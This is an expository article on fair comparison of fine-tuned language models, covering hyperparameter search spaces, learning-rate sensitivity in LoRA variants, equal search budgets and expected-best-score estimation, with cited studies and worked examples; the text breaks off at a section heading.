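# Fair comparison of fine-tuned language models by hyperparameter search and repeated retraining

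## What is compared when language models are fine-tuned

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text and released for general use. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews that people have marked as favourable or unfavourable. To choose between pretrained models, researchers and engineers often fine-tune each one on the same tasks and rank them by score.

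Many models can also attempt a task without further training, from a written instruction called a prompt. One reason to fine-tune a model instead is to reduce running costs. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three small fine-tuned models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four classification tasks. On sorting news by topic, the best small model scored 94.6 out of 100 and the best prompted one 91.4. On film reviews, the prompted models were ahead, 96.5 to 94.8. Newer models have since overtaken both of the prompted ones, so these accuracy gaps may no longer hold. Excluding the one-time cost of training, classifying a million news items cost about $6 to $10 with a fine-tuned model and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted one.

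The accuracy advantage of fine-tuning depends on the task. On a political-science classification task, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports 72.9% for the weakest fine-tuned model and 65.9% for the strongest prompted one. On emotion classification, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that the leading systems without task training came close, on average, to models fine-tuned on data from the same domain.

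Prompted scores can also be an unfair basis for comparison. Pretrained models differ in how much test-like material they were trained on, and an otherwise weaker model can lead because it saw more. To address this, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) gave 61 models the same task-specific fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Model rankings then agreed more closely across benchmarks. The paper calls a model's performance after this fine-tuning its potential, as opposed to its out-of-the-box performance. Potential is the useful measure for someone who plans to adapt a model, but the prompted score is still the right one for someone who will use it as it is. The method cannot be applied to commercial models whose providers do not allow fine-tuning.

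### Two models and one task

Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, fine-tuned four models to classify news sentences as biased or unbiased. Two of them, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3-large, are enough to introduce the parts of a comparison. DeBERTa-v3-large is larger and comes from a model family with a stronger record on general benchmarks.

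The data were 3,700 expert-labelled sentences. Fahs and colleagues put a fifth of them (740) into a test set, used only to score a model after all choices are made. A tenth of the remainder (296) became the validation set, which is kept out of training and used to choose between alternatives. The other 2,664 or so formed the training set, the examples used to adjust the model's weights during fine-tuning.

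Each run also needs hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before it starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into one update) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Fahs and colleagues used a single configuration for every model, with a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 32 and at most ten epochs. They stopped a run early if the validation score had not improved for three epochs, and kept the version from the best epoch. They used a variant of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

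Finally, a run has random parts, such as the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes them. Fahs and colleagues used one seed.

RoBERTa-base had the highest macro-F1 of the four models, at 0.85, and DeBERTa-v3-large had the lowest, at 0.75. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, averages over the classes and has a maximum of 1. RoBERTa-base may not be the better model for this task, because the learning rate was lower than is usual for LoRA-type training. Fahs and colleagues say they may have underestimated DeBERTa-v3-large in particular because they did no hyperparameter search. The order of the models was nearly the same on a second corpus, with RoBERTa-base first and DeBERTa-v3-large last again, which is some evidence that the result was not a fluke of the test set. It does not rule out an effect of the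 learning rate, because the same trained weights were used on both corpora and a model that had trained badly would do badly on both.

### A score belongs to a procedure

Ghosh and colleagues, whose 2025 result Fahs and colleagues cite, reached 0.93 with RoBERTa-base on the same corpus. They updated all of the model's weights, searched for good hyperparameters and averaged over five different splits of the data. The two studies used the same pretrained model and corpus, but their scores are eight points apart. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from the training and how much from the way of testing. Each score is the result of a whole procedure rather than a property of RoBERTa-base alone: a pretrained model, a way of choosing the configuration, a division of the data and one or more seeds.

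Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, drew a related distinction between a trained model, which is one particular set of weights, and the learning approach that produced it. An ordinary significance test on test-set scores compares two trained models, but researchers often read the result as a comparison of the two approaches. To show the difference, Reimers and Gurevych compared an approach with itself, changing only the random numbers. The test should have found a significant difference in at most 5% of pairs, but it found one in 11% to 34%, depending on which of seven text-labelling tasks they used. Selecting the run with the best validation score out of 50 on each side lowered the range only to 9% to 29%.

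Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, wrote the whole procedure as a formula. Let S be the labelled data available for training and validation. Then the procedure P returns a trained model:

P(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

HOpt, short for hyperparameter optimisation, is whatever process picks the configuration, whether a program or a person trying things out. Opt is the training run that uses this configuration. For a comparison of pretrained models, the starting model m is a further input to both, and the steps are:

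1. c = HOpt(m, S): tune on the training and validation data to get a configuration c.
2. h = Opt(m, S, c): train with the winning configuration to get a trained model h.
3. s = score(h, S_test): score h on the test data.
4. μ(m) = E[s]: average the score over the random parts.

The average in the last line is taken over the division of the data into S and S_test, the randomness of training (initial weights, data order), and the randomness of the search, which could find different configurations if run again. Comparing models A and B then means estimating μ(A) − μ(B). In the news-bias study, HOpt returned the same configuration for every model, and the average had one term.

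Estimating μ in full requires a separate search for every repetition. With k repetitions and T trials per search (a trial is one fine-tuning run made to score a configuration), this takes roughly k × T runs. Searching once and retraining the chosen configuration k times takes about k + T runs. With 50 trials and 10 repetitions, that is 60 runs per model instead of 500. However, all ten scores then depend on the same search, and if it picked a poor configuration, further retraining will not reveal it. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the randomness of the search causes about as much variation, on average, as different initial weights do.

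### Three different questions

Much disagreement about which model is better comes from what people put in the place of HOpt. It can return a fixed default configuration, the best configuration from a search of stated size, or, in the imagination, the best configuration there is. These choices correspond to three questions:

- Which model scores higher with given default settings?
- Which model scores higher after a stated amount of tuning?
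- Which model has the highest attainable score?

Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) argued in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that an optimizer's best performance should be distinguished from how easy it is to tune. Optimizers are the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, but the argument also applies to fine-tuning methods. The paper imagines one optimizer that reaches the lowest error, but only in a very narrow range of its hyperparameter, and another that is slightly worse at its best but good across almost the whole range. A benchmark that compares only the best results ranks the first optimizer higher, but someone who can run only a few trials is probably better off with the second.

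An invented example with three pretrained models shows how much the answers can differ. In this example, each trial measures a configuration's accuracy without noise, and the search draws configurations at random.

| Model | Accuracy with default settings | Accuracy across the search space | Expected best of 10 trials | Highest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 86 everywhere | 86.0 | 86 |
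| B | 82 | 88 in 30% of configurations, 82 in the rest | 87.8 | 88 |
| C | 84 | 91 in 2% of configurations, 84 in the rest | 85.3 | 91 |

Model A wins with default settings, B wins after ten trials, and C has the highest attainable score. The fourth column is calculated from the chance that all ten trials miss the good configurations. For B this chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the expected best score is 88 − 6 × 0.03, or 87.8. For C it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which gives 91 − 7 × 0.82, or 85.3. Even without A, the order changes twice, because C leads B with default settings, falls behind by the tenth trial, and leads again from the 42nd trial on.

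Default settings matter to people who will not tune their models. But someone has to choose the defaults, and using one learning rate for all models, as in the news-bias study, is equal treatment only in a formal sense, because that rate may suit one model and not another.

For the second question, *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compares DeBERTa with its successor DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI, a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models got 48 trials, with random values of the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and two other hyperparameters. The paper gives a tuning curve for each model, which plots the best validation score to expect against the number of trials. DeBERTaV3 was ahead at every budget, with strong evidence by the rule of thumb the paper proposes, and it needed only two to six trials to reach high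 accuracy. The size of the budget therefore does not affect which of these two models is better, but it does when the curves cross, as those of B and C do.

The highest attainable score is the hardest of the three to estimate, because no finite search is sure to find it. The best score seen so far can be too low if the search missed the best configuration, or too high if a lucky seed produced it. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, treat each score as an average set by the configuration plus random noise from the seed. The highest attainable score is then the average score of the best configuration in the search space, which they estimate by fitting a curve to the better scores from a random search and extrapolating. The curve fit closely in all three of their test cases, one of which was DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI with 1,024 configurations.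 They checked their assumption about the noise by repeated retraining only in an image-recognition case, so for fine-tuned language models the evidence for it is the quality of the fit.

The conclusions drawn from published comparisons are sometimes broader than the experiments support. *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduces a Turkish language model, describes a systematic hyperparameter search for every pair of model and task, which is considerably more careful than using shared default settings. It then says the search ensures that all models are "evaluated at their best performance". But the search was finite and training used a single seed, so the results show only how the models scored after that much tuning, in that search space, on that run.

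### The steps of a fair comparison

For the second question, which is the one that most fine-tuning comparisons can hope to answer, the work falls into six steps.

1. **Search space:** decide for each model which hyperparameters the search may change, and over what range.
2. **Budget:** fix the number of trials, or the amount of compute, that each model gets on each task.
3. **Tuning data:** set aside validation data for the search and keep the test set out of it.
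4. **Selection:** choose one configuration per model from the validation scores, by a rule that is the same for all models.
5. **Retraining:** fine-tune each pretrained model again with its chosen configuration and several new seeds, and score every run on the test set.
6. **Decision:** judge whether the difference between the models' test scores is large enough, given their spread, to call one model better.

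Even a small hyperparameter search with repeated retraining can take a lot of computation. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compared pretraining methods on 12 datasets, using only six learning rates and five seeds. This took 15,120 fine-tuning runs and about 9,000 GPU hours.

The search space is chosen first because later steps cannot correct a bad one. If the range leaves out a model's good learning rates, the model will score lower than it could, however many trials it gets. A very narrow range around good values makes a model look easy to tune, which is why Lourie and colleagues concluded in 2023 that "fair comparisons need fair search spaces".

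## Which hyperparameters to search, and over what range

The smallest search space is a single configuration shared by every model. A difference in score can then arise because the settings suit one model better than another, even though sharing them is meant to leave the models as the only cause. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, each in a base and a large size, to recognise evasive answers by politicians. They used one set of hyperparameters for all four models "to ensure comparability", and RoBERTa scored higher than DeBERTa-v3 at both sizes. The learning rate was 0.00002, the same as in the news-bias study, and here too DeBERTa-v3 may be worse at the task or only worse at that rate.

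### Curvature and the best learning rate

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's outputs are. Each update moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and the largest safe learning rate depends on the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes as the weights change.

The simplest case has one weight, w, and the loss L(w) = ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The slope at w is λw, so an update with learning rate η gives

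w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

A learning rate of η = 1/λ brings the weight to the minimum in one step. A lower rate takes more steps. At a rate between 1/λ and 2/λ, the weight overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it with each step. Above 2/λ, the weight moves further away with each step, so training fails.

When two models share a learning rate, the choice of rate can decide which one looks better. Suppose that model A's loss has a curvature of 10 and model B's has a curvature of 100. With a shared rate of 0.01, B reaches its minimum in one step, while A still has 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the distance to go after ten steps. With a shared rate of 0.1, A reaches its minimum in one step, while each step multiplies B's distance from its minimum by nine.

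A network has millions of weights or more, and the curvature of its loss differs by direction. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which records how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The same learning rate applies in every direction, so the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, limits how high the rate can be. This leads to the rule of thumb that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ_max. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, but most fine-tuning uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. The rule therefore can't be used to calculate a learning rate, but it may predict which of two starting points needs a lower one.

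In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked this prediction for LoRA and several of its variants. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix W, and the rank is the number of columns in B. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero. The variant PiSSA instead starts A and B from the strongest components of W and subtracts their product from W, so the model's outputs are unchanged at first. Both methods therefore start from the same model, but a small change to A or B generally changes BA more when the matrices start out larger, which is a likely reason for the sharper curvature under PiSSA.

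On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the curvature λ_max was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. The variants OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times the curvature of plain LoRA, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower. The prediction that higher curvature means a lower best learning rate was therefore correct, but it gave only a rough estimate of how much lower.

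### Nine LoRA variants with tuned learning rates

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the variants are better than plain LoRA at all. They first reviewed 64 papers that propose improvements to LoRA, 54 from major conferences and journals and ten preprints. They counted a learning rate as tuned only if the paper tried at least three values for plain LoRA as well as for the proposed method. By this standard, 46 of the 64 used a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned both the learning rate and the batch size and also compared the methods at more than one rank.

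They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, using four pretrained models (Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B) and tasks in mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. Most of the learning-rate grids had four values for each power of ten. The grid for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, for instance, had twelve values, from 0.000011 to 0.0063. For some combinations of model and task, the grid also covered several batch sizes (between 16 and 512) and ranks (between 4 and 256). Each score for Qwen and Gemma is an average of three runs, but each Llama score comes from a single run. Only two of the combinations, Qwen on mathematics and Gemma on commonsense reasoning, included all nine variants. The rest included four or fewer.

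When the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, the best scores were close. On Qwen, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. At rank 128, the gaps on Gemma and Llama-2-7B were between 0.43 and 1.75 points. The paper summarizes the differences as 1–2%, although one gap, for Gemma on programming at rank 4, was 2.15 points.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, that well-configured plain LoRA matches or beats most of them. LoRA-One may be an exception. The paper that introduced it reported a gain of about 2% over plain LoRA after a thorough search of learning rates, but neither of Lee and colleagues' full comparisons included it.

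The mathematics scores for Gemma-3-1B show how a fixed learning rate could have produced larger gains. Each score is the average accuracy, in percent, on two problem sets, at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.000063 | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
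| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| 0.002 | 13.33 | 9.57 | −3.76 |
| 0.0063 | 0.00 | 0.33 | +0.33 |

If both methods were trained at a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA would appear to improve accuracy by half, from 9.12 to 13.67. At 0.00063, PiSSA does worse, scoring 19.11 against the other method's 20.46. When each method has its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 20.68 to 20.46. Both of these scores have a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 over three runs, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.6, and a lead of 0.22 is no evidence that either method is better.

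The best scores are probably a little too high. Lee and colleagues describe no validation set, and the peaks they report are the highest average scores on the test data. Picking the highest of twelve noisy averages favours those raised by chance. Every method in the table had the same grid and a similar amount of noise, so this should have raised all the peaks by similar amounts. It cannot explain differences of four or five points at a shared learning rate, but it is another reason not to rank the methods by tenths of a point.

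This study compared fine-tuning methods, so it shows how a shared learning rate can mislead but does not rank pretrained models. Its tables also contain some evidence that the best learning rate differs between pretrained models. With plain LoRA, rank 128, batch size 64 and the same mathematics data, the best rate was 0.0002 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.00063 for Gemma-3-1B. At their own best rates, Qwen scored 49.60 and Gemma 20.46, a gap of 29 points. At a shared rate of 0.00002, Qwen scored about one point lower and Gemma eleven points lower, which widened the gap to 39 points. At 0.0011 the gap was 21 points, and at 0.002 training failed for Qwen and Gemma led by 13.33 to 1.27. Curvature may be the cause here too, but the study compared curvature only between methods on the same pretrained model.

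### Which hyperparameters matter most

The learning rate should come first in almost any search. With PiSSA on Gemma, Lee and colleagues got no more than 16.1% when they fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and tried three batch sizes. When they fixed the batch size and searched the learning rate instead, they got about 20.6% with each of the three batch sizes. He and colleagues found that LoRA and its variants are much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters.

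Batch size matters mainly because it changes which learning rate is best. A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples and leaves fewer updates per epoch, so it usually works best with a higher learning rate. For plain LoRA on Gemma, the best rate rose from 0.0002 at batch size 16 to 0.00063 at 64 and 0.0011 at 128, while the best score stayed between 20.0 and 20.5. Changing the batch size without searching the learning rate again can therefore change which method scores higher. At a fixed rate of 0.0002, plain LoRA beat PiSSA by 20.00 to 19.09 at batch size 16 but lost by 17.54 to 20.68 at batch size 64. According to Lee and colleagues, *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that batch size could account for the reported advantages of PiSSA and another variant, MiLoRA. At batch sizes of 256 and above, the best scores of plain LoRA and PiSSA began to fall even with a tuned learning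 rate.

Rank and length of training affect the scores more directly. In these experiments, a higher rank and more training both helped, provided that the learning rate was retuned. The best rate for plain LoRA on Gemma was 5.6 times lower at rank 256 than at rank 4, and about three times lower with 395,000 training examples than with 5,000. Some earlier papers found no steady benefit from a higher rank, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to those papers using one learning rate for all ranks.

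If a search can cover only one hyperparameter, it should be the learning rate, at a small or medium batch size. With more computation, the number of epochs and the batch size are reasonable additions, as is the rank for LoRA. Some settings are partly interchangeable, which reduces the number to search. For example, LoRA multiplies the product BA by a scaling factor, which Lee and colleagues left at 1 because theoretical work suggests that tuning it is equivalent to tuning the learning rate.

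Hyperparameters left out of the search still have the same values for every method. Lee and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, warm-up period (when the learning rate gradually increases at the start of training), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and placement of the LoRA matrices for every method. They took most of these settings from PiSSA, although the papers behind MiLoRA, DoRA and a further variant, Init[AB], had used different ones. PiSSA gained no clear advantage from this, but if it had won by two points, the use of its own settings would have been one possible explanation.

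### Spacing the grid

Doubling the learning rate doubles the size of each step, whether the rate goes from 0.00001 to 0.00002 or from 0.0001 to 0.0002. A grid of learning rates should therefore be logarithmic, with each value a fixed multiple of the one before. Of nine values spaced logarithmically from 0.00001 to 0.001, four are below 0.0001, compared with only one if the values are spaced evenly. Random search should likewise draw the logarithm of the learning rate, rather than the rate itself, uniformly from the range.

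With four values for each power of ten, neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of about 1.8. On Gemma, missing plain LoRA's best rate by one such step lowered its score by 0.6 or 0.7 points. A grid with one value for each power of ten is much riskier, as the table above shows. If both methods get the grid 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002, PiSSA wins by 20.68 to 17.54. If both get 0.000063, 0.00063 and 0.0063, plain LoRA wins by 20.46 to 19.11. Each grid gives both methods the same three values and spans a factor of 100, so the result depends on where the values fall.

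### Search spaces for models of different sizes

Model size can give a useful first guess at the learning rate, but a search range based on size alone can be wrong for some models. By convention, larger models often get lower rates. The mathematics experiments with plain LoRA at rank 128 and batch size 128 fit this pattern, with a best rate of 0.00063 for Llama-2-7B and 0.0011 for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. But Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller still, needed a lower rate than Gemma when both used batch size 64.

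A safer approach is to start every model on the same wide, coarse grid and then add finer values around each model's best result. The final ranges may differ between models, as long as the same procedure produced them. In *Stay Tuned*, Halfon, Gretz and colleagues (2024) based their ranges on preliminary experiments with each model and fine-tuning method. For full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, they searched learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.00001 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and from 0.000001 to 0.00001 for Llama-3-8B. Such preliminary runs are part of the search, so a fair comparison counts them towards each model's budget.

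Each trial takes more compute with a larger model, so researchers tend to run fewer of them. Lee and colleagues, for example, did only single runs on Llama. Memory can also limit the batch size. Sage and Greco could fit only 16 examples at a time for DeBERTa-v3-large, so they summed the gradients from two batches before each update to keep the effective batch size at 32, the same as for their other models.

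### Extending the range until the best value is inside it

If the best value in a search lies at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie outside it. The search should then continue in that direction until the scores get worse. If the search for plain LoRA on Gemma had stopped at 0.0002, the best score would have been 17.54, at the upper edge. The next three values score 19.73, 20.46 and 19.83, so the best value now has a lower score on each side. A comparison of Icelandic language models, described in a later section, applied this rule.

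Because scores are noisy, it is safer to continue past the first drop until scores have fallen by clearly more than the run-to-run spread. For plain LoRA on Qwen at rank 8 and batch size 16, the averages at four successive learning rates were 48.90, 48.41, 49.05 and 47.64. Stopping at the second value would have missed the highest score, though only by a margin smaller than the noise. A best value at the edge of the range is no cause for concern if that edge is a natural limit, such as a dropout of zero or the largest batch that fits in memory.

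A paper should report where in the search range its best values were. Halfon and colleagues ranked configurations by how well they worked across 15 datasets and published the top four for each model and method. For Mistral with LoRA, all four use a learning rate of 0.00005, the lowest value in the grid. The top configuration for Llama with LoRA also uses the lowest value, and the top one for full fine-tuning of Llama uses the highest. The preliminary experiments may have ruled out values outside the grid. If they did not, the tuned scores may be too low, possibly by different amounts for the two models.

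### Opposite conclusions from different search spaces

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the choice of search space can reverse the conclusion of a comparison even when researchers act in good faith. Its main example compares three optimizers for VGG16, an image-recognition network: SGD, which moves the weights directly down the slope of the loss; heavy ball, which adds momentum from earlier steps; and Adam, which also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope.

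Cooper and colleagues first repeated a well-known comparison that had searched the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Adam did worse than the other two optimizers. They then also searched ε, a normally tiny constant in Adam's divisor that prevents division by zero, and all three optimizers performed about equally well. The confidence intervals in the first experiment would have supported the claim that Adam is worse, which the second experiment contradicted. A significance test measures only the noise in results from one search space, not how the results would change with a different space.

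When ε is much larger than the slopes, Adam divides every weight's step by almost the same number, which makes it nearly the same algorithm as heavy ball with a different learning rate. Cooper and colleagues later used values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², far above the level where this happens. So the second search shows how well Adam can do with all its settings available, while the first is closer to a test of whether Adam's distinctive feature helps. Which search is fair depends on the question being asked, and the same problem arises whenever a search space is wide enough for one method to behave like another.

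To define the danger precisely, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that tries to mislead a researcher. The demon may choose the search ranges and seeds, run searches again and discard results, all within an expected time t. A method of drawing conclusions is safe if, for every claim p,

not (◇ₜ B(p) and ◇ₜ B(not p))

Here B(p) means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ before a statement means that the demon can make it true within time t. The demon must not be able to produce both a conclusion and its opposite. A researcher can meet this condition by concluding p only when the results support it and no search the demon could run in time t would support the opposite.

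Nobody can check all possible searches, so the paper also offers a version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group leads to it. The proof of safety assumes that the permitted search ranges are similar: no configuration may be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. The number of groups must then be at least

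R = √(t · e^(γK) / K)

If time is counted in trials, the demon has 1,000 trials, and each group contains ten, the guarantee requires 17 groups (170 trials) when γ is 0.1 and 1,485 groups (nearly 15,000 trials) when γ is 1. It is therefore practical only if researchers already agree closely on the range. It also protects against inconsistent conclusions rather than wrong ones. If ε stays at its default in every trial, all the groups may wrongly agree that Adam is worse.

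For this reason, Cooper and colleagues started their test by shifting the range of ε until Adam's scores began to worsen, and they recommend generally including such values. They then ran 200 random trials for each optimizer and used a looser form of the agreement test. They drew 11 results at random, noted the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. The majority conclusion was that SGD does not outperform Adam in 79% of the draws, and that heavy ball does not outperform Adam in 83%. Both conclusions therefore meet a 75% agreement threshold, but only the one about heavy ball meets an 80% threshold, and neither meets a 90% threshold.

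A researcher who fine-tunes two pretrained models with 40 random trials each can divide each model's trials into four groups of ten and check whether the same model performs better in every group. This requires no training beyond the search itself.

### The case for shared settings

Shared settings are simple to describe and need little compute. They also make it harder for researchers to favour one model by giving it a better search space, and they may suit readers who will never tune a model themselves.

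Their main weakness is that they can misstate the difference between models by a large amount. Halfon and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with the default settings of a popular software library, including a learning rate of 0.00005. They also searched for the best configuration for each model and dataset, using validation data to choose it and test data to score it. These are the average test scores with 1,000 training examples:

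| Task | Llama, shared default | Mistral, shared default | Gap | Llama, tuned | Mistral, tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 72.11 | 14.73 | 57.38 | 81.48 | 78.14 | 3.34 |
| Summarisation | 23.06 | 16.86 | 6.20 | 29.28 | 29.07 | 0.21 |
| Question answering | 53.97 | 35.59 | 18.38 | 67.64 | 66.69 | 0.95 |

Llama came first with both the shared default and the searched hyperparameters, so the default gave the right order in this case. But it inflated Llama's classification lead from about three points to 57. The default learning rate was five times the highest value in either model's search range, and it lowered Mistral's score far more than Llama's.

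For readers who will not tune, the natural comparison gives each model its developer's recommended settings. Halfon and colleagues did this with LoRA, except that they trained for ten epochs instead of the recommended three. In classification with 1,000 examples, Llama scored 79.70 and Mistral 54.58. After a full search, Llama scored 81.84 and Mistral 79.54. Someone who intends to copy the recommended settings would do much better with Llama. However, the gap under those settings mostly reflects the quality of the two recommendations, and a better recommendation for Mistral could remove most of it without any change to the model.

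The argument that a search takes too long is strong when a single run takes days, but many comparisons use small models and datasets. All the fine-tuning that Sage and Greco report took about six hours on one graphics processor. Their main comparison used 12 runs, three seeds for each of four models. Trying four more learning rates once per model would have added 16 runs, which would probably have taken a few hours.

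Short lists of good configurations can reduce the amount of searching further. Halfon and colleagues tested their lists on datasets that weren't used to choose them. Trying the top four configurations gave almost all the benefit of longer lists, except for Mistral with LoRA. Using only the top one affected the models unequally. In classification with full fine-tuning and 1,000 examples, Llama scored one point lower than with a full search, while Mistral scored twelve points lower.

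One full fine-tuning configuration is on both models' short lists: a learning rate of 0.000005 with cosine decay, a batch size of 8 and five epochs. It would have been a much fairer shared setting than the library's default, but Halfon and colleagues found it only by searching each model's hyperparameters separately.

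## How many configurations each model gets

When each model has its own hyperparameter search, a model that gets more trials has an advantage unrelated to its quality, because the best validation score found so far never falls as a search continues. An equal search budget removes this advantage, but researchers can equalize the number of trials, the compute or how completely they tune each model, and this choice can change which model wins.

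### Three kinds of equal budget

The simplest rule gives every model the same number of trials. This favours large models, because each of their trials uses more compute. If the larger of two models takes four times as long per run, it gets four times the compute when both get 50 trials. When the number of trials is small, the rule also favours models that work well with most settings over models that need a precise learning rate.

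If each model gets the same total compute C, a model whose average run uses c gets C/c trials. With 100 GPU hours, a model that needs one hour per run gets 100 trials, and a model that needs four hours gets 25. This favours small, fast models, because the larger model's search is less thorough. For models of different sizes, Lourie and colleagues recommended in 2023 multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per run, measured for example in arithmetic operations. The search space also affects compute per run, since training for four epochs takes about four times as long as training for one. After adjusting for compute in this way, Lourie and colleagues found weak evidence that leaving DeBERTaV3's number of epochs at the default of three was better than searching over it.

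Researchers can also tune each model until its score stops rising. This gives a sensitive model as many trials as it needs and comes closest to comparing the highest attainable scores, but the result no longer reflects how much work each model took. The search can also stop too early. Model C in the invented example of the first section scores 91 in 2% of configurations and 84 in the rest. A researcher who stops after ten trials in a row without improvement would stop with a best score of 84 about 80% of the time.

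*Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) gave two early examples of how the budget can change which model scores higher. In one, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a small neural network each got 50 random trials at sorting film-review sentences into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network for larger ones. But a run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a run of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so all 50 logistic regression trials took about as long as two of the network's. If both models were given equal time, the network would need a much larger budget to get ahead, and might not get ahead at all.

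The other example measured the search budget in time. It compared three inputs to a classifier: fixed word vectors, the output of the early pretrained model ELMo with its weights frozen, and the output of ELMo with its weights fine-tuned. The word vectors did best with less than two hours of search, frozen ELMo did best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo did best with ten days. An earlier study had concluded that freezing ELMo is better than fine-tuning it, but this was correct only for the middle range of budgets.

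Card and colleagues doubted that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. Popular models tend to have better search spaces because many people have already worked with them, and nobody can count those earlier trials. At best, researchers can show how the result depends on the search budget, which takes less computation than it might seem.

### The expected best score after n trials

A search with B trials yields one best score. A reader with a smaller budget wants to know what to expect from n trials, where n is less than B. Repeating the search many times with n trials would answer this but cost far too much. Card and colleagues showed that the scores from a single random search are enough for an estimate:

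1. Random search draws every configuration independently, so the scores are independent draws from one distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less.
2. The best of n trials is v or less only if all n trials are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ.
3. Sort the B observed scores from lowest to highest, v(1) to v(B). A share i/B of them are no higher than v(i), so i/B is an estimate of F(v(i)).
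4. The probability that the best of n trials equals v(i) is then (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ.
5. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

In one line, the expected best score is

E(n) = Σ v(i) · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ], with i running from 1 to B

Suppose that five random trials of model A score 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90, and five of model B score 84, 85, 86, 86 and 87. For n = 1, every score has a weight of 1/5, and the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 85.0 for A and 85.6 for B. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the result for A is

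(80 × 1 + 82 × 3 + 85 × 5 + 88 × 7 + 90 × 9) / 25 = 87.08

The same weights give 86.16 for B. Model B is therefore the better choice with a budget of one trial, and model A with two or more. At n = 5, A leads by 89.08 to 86.66.

These figures compare the models at equal numbers of trials. If a run of A takes five times as much compute as a run of B, then at equal compute one trial of A (85.0) should be compared with five of B (86.66), and B scores higher. A researcher who has recorded the average compute per run can plot the same scores against either the number of trials or total compute without any further training.

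The formula assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to grid search or to methods that choose each configuration using earlier results. It also can't predict what happens beyond B trials, because it never gives a value above the best score observed. The curve flattens as n grows even if the search was far from finding the best configuration, so a flat curve does not prove that a model is fully tuned.

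### Bias and variance

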